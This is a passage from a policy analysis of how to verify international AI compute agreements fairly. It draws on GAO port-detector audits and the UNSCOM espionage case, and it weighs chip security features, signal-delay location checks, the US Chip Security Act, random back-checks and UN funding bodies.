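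The hosts had accepted American equipment, training and money, but many did not inspect as thoroughly as American officials wanted. They were short of staff, and port operators did not want delays. Two operators in Panama refused to scan more because they saw no economic benefit. GAO's audit shows that a recipient can neglect its provider's wishes for ordinary reasons. It cannot show whether anyone favoured American shippers, because GAO did not compare how officers treated cargo from different countries. The cargo-tracking system the State Department now wants to install in Panama may meet the same reluctance.

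#### When the money ran out

For the 2013 budget, the Obama administration proposed cutting the initiative's funding from $132.7 million to $19.6 million. The NNSA suspended negotiations with 17 countries and cancelled equipment planned for five others. Its officials worried that governments would trust the agency less. The officials also expected several hosts, including Kenya and Bangladesh, to need help beyond the usual three years.

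The ports did better than this suggests. A second GAO audit, *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2016), reports that by late 2015 the hosts had taken over the upkeep of the detectors at 35 of the 45 ports. The Netherlands had gone further some years earlier, replacing four American detectors in Rotterdam with more than 40 that it bought itself. However, the count of 35 covers only who paid for upkeep, not whether anyone responded to the detectors' alarms.

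The figures for the wider American programme, which also equipped land borders and airports, are harder to trust. About 45 per cent of its 575 sites were in Russia, which ended most nuclear cooperation with the United States in December 2014. The Americans no longer knew what condition those sites were in, but they still counted 453 sites as maintained by the host country. About 316 sites were outside Russia, so the 453 must have included well over 100 Russian ones. An international body that counted how many national authorities had received equipment, or had promised to maintain it, could make the same mistake.

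### Intelligence gathering through UNSCOM

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The commission had few staff of its own, so governments lent it inspectors and usually kept paying them. The United States also lent U-2 reconnaissance aircraft and supplied intelligence and surveillance equipment. It was hardly a neutral supplier, since it wanted to keep sanctions on Iraq, and from October 1998 US law made removing Saddam Hussein's government official policy.

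UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and some 690 tonnes of chemical agents. By 1995 it had noticed that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and concluded that Iraq had run a biological weapons programme. Iraq admitted this after denying it for four years. UNSCOM also suspected that Iraq was still hiding weapons. After the invasion of 2003, an American-led survey found no hidden stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

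In the mid-1990s UNSCOM began listening to the radio traffic of Iraqi security units, which were moving documents and equipment before inspectors arrived, and it needed help from national intelligence services to decipher the recordings. In January 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used this operation for its own spying. In March the Post added that American technicians, without telling the commission, had hidden listening devices in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. American officials maintained that the intelligence work had served disarmament. Richard Butler, the Australian who headed UNSCOM, denied that he had let it become a tool of American espionage.

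The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, after months of Iraqi restrictions on their work and just before four days of American and British bombing. The revelations then made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. A year later the Security Council replaced it with a new commission, whose inspectors were UN employees. Iraq did not admit them until November 2002, so nearly four years passed without UN weapons inspections there, apart from limited IAEA visits to declared nuclear material.

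Iraq had called the inspectors spies long before 1999, and it expelled the American ones in November 1997. The accusation was partly true, but it also suited a government with things to hide. The 38,000 munitions existed whether or not a camera relay contained a listening device, yet any government that disliked UNSCOM's other conclusions could now cite the spying instead of addressing the evidence.

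A dispute over a laboratory test shows that the supplier's identity mattered even before the scandal. In June 1998 an American army laboratory reported traces of VX, a nerve agent, on fragments of Iraqi missile warheads. Iraq, which denied ever putting VX in warheads, rejected the result. UNSCOM sent further fragments to laboratories in the United States, France and Switzerland. The Swiss laboratory found no trace of chemical weapons, and the French one found a compound that could have come from a nerve agent or from detergent. Because these were different fragments, the later tests did not disprove the first result. If UNSCOM had also sent the first samples to a Swiss laboratory, Iraq would have had weaker grounds for rejecting the result.

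The reports of spying in the UNSCOM case had substance, so the case does not show, as is sometimes claimed, that suspicion alone can ruin an inspectorate. Es Salam is the better example of doubts that survived without proof. But UNSCOM does show that a supplier's misconduct can discredit findings unrelated to it. An AI authority could count every chip correctly and still fail to convince a Chinese operator if its cameras turned out to send pictures to Washington.

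### From reactors to data centres

The United States could hand over its inspections in Japan to the IAEA because the agency already had its own procedures and inspectors. American checks on exported chips resemble the bilateral inspections before 1963, but no international agency exists to take them over, so a host that objects to American officials in its data centres cannot ask for neutral inspectors instead.

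The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals, but they also had a common interest in keeping other states from getting the bomb, and both supported the NPT. This helps explain why a supplier would insist on strict inspections of its own customers. American and Chinese suppliers of AI have no comparable treaty. Washington wants to know whether a Chinese company is renting American chips, and Beijing may well want to hide it. The two governments might still agree to keep very dangerous AI systems out of other hands, which would make the nuclear comparison much closer.

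Some of the technical problems of verifying reactors also arise with data centres. In 1991 analysts could estimate from the cooling towers how much heat the Algerian reactor might produce, but not what it was for. The cooling equipment on a data centre's roof similarly hints at its size but reveals little about which model is in training. The comparison is weaker in other respects. Inspectors can measure plutonium, which is hard to make without a large installation, whereas an operator can switch a chip from permitted to forbidden work in seconds and leave no radioactive trace. The supplier also sends updates throughout a data centre's life, so the software may change within days of an inspector approving it.

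The four cases came to light through leaks, government audits and declassified documents. A case in which a supplier quietly persuaded a national office to overlook something would probably not be among them, and neither would the thousands of inspections in which nothing unusual happened, so the four cannot show how often a supplier's identity affects a finding. In none of them is a national inspector known to have changed a result to please the country that had equipped his office.

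These cases are also a poor basis for comparing the two providers. The United States is the supplier in three of them and the source of most of the documents for the fourth. Its auditors publish unflattering reports, and its archives eventually declassify some secret records. China has no counterpart to GAO that publishes such detailed audits of its foreign aid, so the shortage of Chinese cases may reflect gaps in the records more than Chinese conduct.

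## Designs that would make the source of assistance matter less

Engineers and diplomats have proposed many ways to keep an inspector's findings independent of whoever equipped his office. Hardly anyone has tried them, and it seems nobody has in a country with both American and Chinese data centres, so the case for them rests mostly on argument and calculation. Most of the technical proposals are designed to catch a government that is determined to cheat. They would also help with a government that merely fears its provider, unless the provider built the measuring equipment.

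### Checks that do not rely on the host

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself. Their working paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and has not been formally peer reviewed. The trust column in this table is partly inference.

| Method | How it works | Whom the inspector must still trust | Readiness |
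|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of what it ran | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Versions exist, but attackers can probably break them |
| Network taps | A device copies a sample of the data passing between chips | The maker of the tap | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and heat sensors | Inspectors compare the readings with the declared work | The maker of the sensors | Unsolved technical problems; small amounts of undeclared work could escape |
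| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Employees willing to speak | Ready, but of uncertain effect |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Their own ability to spot a lie | Ready, but of uncertain effect |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for violations by their own methods | The state that shares the intelligence | In use, but hard for others to check |

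Several of these methods would work together. Suppose an operator declares that it trained a model, and hands over the code, the data and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Inspectors pick one interval at random, repeat that stretch of training on chips they control, and check whether the result roughly matches the next saved copy. Power readings then help show whether the site did any undeclared work. An operator might be able to fake the saved copies, and researchers are still working on tests to catch this.

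Security features in the chip give the clearest view of what it is doing, but they depend most on the supplier. A chip with secure boot runs only system software that has been approved, normally by the company that sold the chip. A Chinese inspector would have no reason to accept Nvidia's word for what an Nvidia chip ran, though an American inspector might. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to give an international verifier the power of approval instead, but warn that flaws in the hardware could mean replacing the chips, at a cost of about $120 billion for four million H100s. In at least one small trial of the general idea, the UK's AI Security Institute used such features to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit.

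Separate devices avoid some of this dependence because both sides can examine them first. Baker and colleagues suggest a simple, standard, open-source design. The state under inspection would scan the devices and take apart a random sample, and could keep them off the internet. After what happened to UNSCOM's camera relay, a host would be sensible to insist on this. But a recipient with few engineers might ask its provider to examine the devices, and would then depend on the provider again.

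Other researchers are also cautiously optimistic. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines five families of possible agreements. It finds workable approaches even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, although the researchers expect severe political difficulty over mobile devices such as weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews the nuclear agency's methods one by one for their use in AI. Such a review can show that a method has a precedent, but the method would still need testing in a data centre.

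### Finding a chip by the delay of its signal

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip, which signs it with its own secret key and returns it within 10 milliseconds. The signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore and the mainland is further, so the chip is not in either.

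An operator can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so the chip cannot appear nearer to the server than it is. It can easily appear further away, because cables bend and routers delay messages. A chip on a poor connection in rural Zambia might fail the test without having moved. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out the chip being in China.

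The method would be little help in finding the 48 missing chips if they were in a warehouse across town, because even a reply within one millisecond places a chip only within 100 kilometres. The test also does not show what the chip is computing. If someone copied the secret key into another device near the server, that device could answer in the chip's place.

If an American company or agency ran the servers used to locate chips, a host country would depend on Washington to learn where its own chips were. An international body could run its own servers instead. It would need only a chip's public key to check the chip's signature, and the manufacturer can publish that key without revealing the secret one. The American government would probably refuse to give the body control over the software on American chips, but the body could check locations without that control. It would still have to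 trust the manufacturer not to keep copies of the secret keys, though it could test that trust by visiting a few chips in person.

### The American bill

The Chip Security Act would give location checks a basis in American law. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *Chip Security Act Passes US House Foreign Affairs Committee* reports that the committee's version does not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off-switch, and that the Commerce Department may waive some of its rules.

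The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would make the department require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips within a year of the bill becoming law. Signals that reveal a chip's location would qualify, as would "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, since otherwise operators can move things before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, and it also applies to inspections by a national authority, because an operator who knew the date of a visit could borrow 48 chips for the afternoon to hide a shortfall.

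The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment, so the claim rests on his account of the conversation.

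Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to include the bill in the annual defence legislation. Congress has passed that legislation every year for half a century, so the bill will probably become law, but it had not yet become law when she wrote.

Even then, it would cover only American technology, leaving a gap like the one in Malaysia's planned register. Baker and colleagues report that Huawei has built or announced its own chip security features, so a Chinese counterpart is conceivable.

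The Senate has also passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* puts the reward at 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected. Under the bill, an engineer in Johor could earn a great deal by reporting a diverted chip but nothing by reporting an oversized training run. An international programme would have to reward both kinds of report, whichever country's company was responsible.

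### Inspectors from outside and tools from both providers

The most direct institutional change would be to have international inspectors make the finding instead of the host state. The host's national authority would pass on the operator's form and escort the inspectors, who would count the chips and write the report. An official who feared losing American aid could then truthfully tell the embassy that the finding was not his. The provider would have less reason to punish his government, though it might still resent him for admitting the inspectors promptly.

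Many governments will see such inspections as an intrusion on their sovereignty, but members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have accepted them under rules that apply to large and small states alike. The inspectors' independence may be harder to secure. When governments lend inspectors and keep paying them, as they did at UNSCOM, dependence becomes a problem for the inspectorate instead of the host. An inspection body can reduce this dependence, at some expense, by hiring its own staff and sending teams of mixed nationality.

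If the host remains responsible for counting, it could count each site twice, once with American software and once with Chinese. If the counts matched, neither provider could easily have rigged them alone. If they differed, someone would have to open the racks to find out which was wrong.

The providers are the main obstacle. Washington already excludes Chinese companies from its export packages and would probably regard a Chinese device beside a row of Nvidia chips as a spying risk. Beijing could raise the same objection to an American device beside Huawei's. The authority might get around this by using jointly examined devices with no network connection and letting only a total leave the building. For a simple count, it may not need either provider's software, because a barcode scanner from a third country can read serial numbers.

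### Published lists of assistance

Each recipient could publish a list of who trained each team at its national authority, who supplied the software and who maintains it. An international inspectorate could use the list to decide where rechecking would be most useful. For example, it would have more reason to recheck an American-supplied site if the office that inspected it used American software and all the office's staff had taken an American course.

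The list could leave out prices, technical details and the names of individual officials, since suppliers may object that their contracts are confidential. A government might omit an embarrassing gift, so providers could also publish lists of what they gave, and comparing the lists would reveal anything that only one side had left out. This would work better for American grants, which already appear in public notices, than for Chinese contracts, about which less is public.

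If a list of where inspectors trained is published, a Chinese operator who disliked a finding could use it to dismiss the inspectors as American-trained, even if they had counted correctly. Sending teams whose members trained in different countries would weaken that complaint.

A list does not make a state any less dependent on its provider. It is cheap, though, and it lets outsiders ask better questions.

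### Random back-checks

Suppose a national authority has reported on 20 sites and misreported two of them. A second team, independent of the authority and both providers, rechecks five sites chosen at random. The first misreported site escapes with probability 15/20. If it does, the second escapes with probability 14/19. The chance that both escape is therefore

(15/20) × (14/19) = 0.55,

so the team catches at least one of them 45 per cent of the time. If it rechecks ten sites, the chance that both escape is (10/20) × (9/19), or 24 per cent, and it catches at least one 76 per cent of the time.

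These figures assume that a second visit always reveals the error. The table also shows the results if each visit to a misreported site has a one-in-five chance of missing the error.

| Sites rechecked out of 20 | Two misreported, recheck never misses | Two misreported, recheck misses one in five | One misreported, recheck never misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 37% | 25% |
| 10 | 76% | 65% | 50% |
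| 14 | 92% | 81% | 70% |

A fairly small sample might still deter false reports. In the earlier model of suppressed findings, which used invented numbers, the authority switched to honest reporting once the chance of exposure passed 15 per cent. Rechecking four of 20 sites gives each a 20 per cent chance of a second visit. That would be enough even if nothing else could expose a false report, provided that exposure carried the penalty assumed in the model.

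Repeating the checks also helps. If the same two misreports stay on file and the team draws five new sites at random each year, it has an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one misreport within three years. An operator who put a site in order before it was checked would escape detection, but would then have to keep it in order.

Back-checks are better at finding errors than at proving bias. Suppose ten of the 20 sites are American-supplied and ten Chinese-supplied, and both errors favour American suppliers. An authority that made mistakes at random would produce this pattern 24 per cent of the time, so it would be unfair to accuse anyone of bias. If there were four errors, all four would favour American suppliers by chance only about 4 per cent of the time. A state with three data centres will never provide that much evidence, so an inspectorate might have to combine results from several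 states that rely on the same provider.

The second team can also save time by sampling chips instead of counting them all. At a site with 2,048 declared chips, of which 48 are missing, it could pick 100 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. It would find at least one missing about 91 per cent of the time, or about 70 per cent with 50 serial numbers. Baker and colleagues propose a similar but larger scheme, in which a verifier would trace random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. That would help with undeclared sites, which a sample of declared buildings cannot include.

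Governments will dislike paying for a second visit that implies the first one was dishonest. The cost is modest if the sample is small, and the implied insult is weaker if every member, including the United States and China, gets the same treatment. Operators who worry about confidentiality can be told that the team will read serial numbers and will not access any models. An agreement could count a host's refusal to admit the team as a violation, a possibility Baker and colleagues mention.

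The main weakness is the evidence, since the Gujarat trial never tested back-checks by themselves.

### Pooled money through the United Nations

A provider has less influence over a national authority if a common fund pays for the authority's training and equipment. In the United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (July 2025), Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion. It would concentrate on countries with almost no AI capacity and help them acquire basic skills, computing power, data, models and a national strategy. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, so a donor that offered to draft one would often have been writing the country's first.

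Donors would sit on the fund's steering committee with UN bodies and representatives of the recipients, and independent technical panels would assess the projects. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions. These arrangements would make it harder for one donor to reward a friendly ministry, but they would not eliminate donors' influence, especially if one donor provided much of the money.

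The proposal also has a second channel, for help in kind. Companies could provide computing or training at cost or below the market price, "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". A recipient might receive American or Chinese equipment through a UN matching scheme and still depend on the supplier for repairs, as if it had dealt with the company directly.

#### The money so far

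Guterres set the target at $3 billion in a February 2026 speech at the summit in New Delhi. The UN's text, *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*, names no donor and no sum already pledged, but records that member states had agreed to form a network for exchanging help with AI capacity-building. The 2025 report had suggested several less conventional sources of money, such as a voluntary contribution from technology companies of 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions, bonds backed by donors' future payments, and debt relief for countries that invest in AI.

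The timing is poor. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) reports that Guterres warned in January of the UN's "imminent financial collapse" and that development aid was shrinking too. Even the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which the 2025 report presents as a model, raised only $11.34 billion of its $18 billion goal in its latest round, according to Business Day's *SA doubles Global Fund pledge while key donors scale back* (2025).

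The United States pledged $4.6 billion to the health fund (Think Global Health's *The United States Maintains Its Global Fund Commitment*), or about 40 per cent of that total. A pooled fund can therefore depend heavily on one provider. But the pledge shows that the Trump administration will pay into a common fund if it likes the fund's approach, so American support for a fund on AI is possible.

A fund just for inspection would need much less money. The UN counts 92 states as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, landlocked or small islands. If a small national authority cost $500,000 a year, a figure used only for illustration, paying for one in each of these states would cost $46 million a year. Over four years, that would be $184 million, or about 6 per cent of the $3 billion target.

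That would let the authorities choose their own instructors and tools, which should reduce the problems of skewed training and borrowed software. It would do little to ease a government's fear of losing its chips.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every government. Neither has a mandate to inspect anything, but both could help verification indirectly by giving states a place to agree on what counts as a sound measurement before a dispute arises over a particular data centre.

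The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas the report covers, including the science of AI, human rights, and the management and reliability of AI systems. If the panel later judged which methods of counting chips or checking training runs were reliable, a ministry in Dakar could rely on its opinion instead of a supplier's. Another UN body, the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, has already produced a brief on AI verification, which CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes.

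The UN's AI panel includes two Americans and two Chinese, and its members serve for three years. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of developing countries, argues that such bodies have to balance scientific freedom with political legitimacy. In a small sign of that difficulty, Ukraine abstained when the General Assembly voted to approve the members, because one of them was Russian.

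The first Global Dialogue on AI met in Geneva in July 2026. More than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. An inspectorate that also trained its members' staff might appeal to governments and to the groups that put safety first. By November, new co-chairs were preparing a second Dialogue (Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

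China has voted for this work. AP (2026) reports that the Assembly approved the panel's members in February by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against. The vote did not commit China to pay anything, and China has kept its own channels for AI assistance, including WAICO.

The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence" and complained that its selection had not been transparent. She also said that her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian states might influence. That worry is reasonable for an inspectorate too, and rules on who appoints the staff and who can see the files could partly address it. But such rules would not address her broader objection to any UN authority over AI. The panel could start work despite the American vote, but inspectors would need American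 consent to enter a data centre in the United States.
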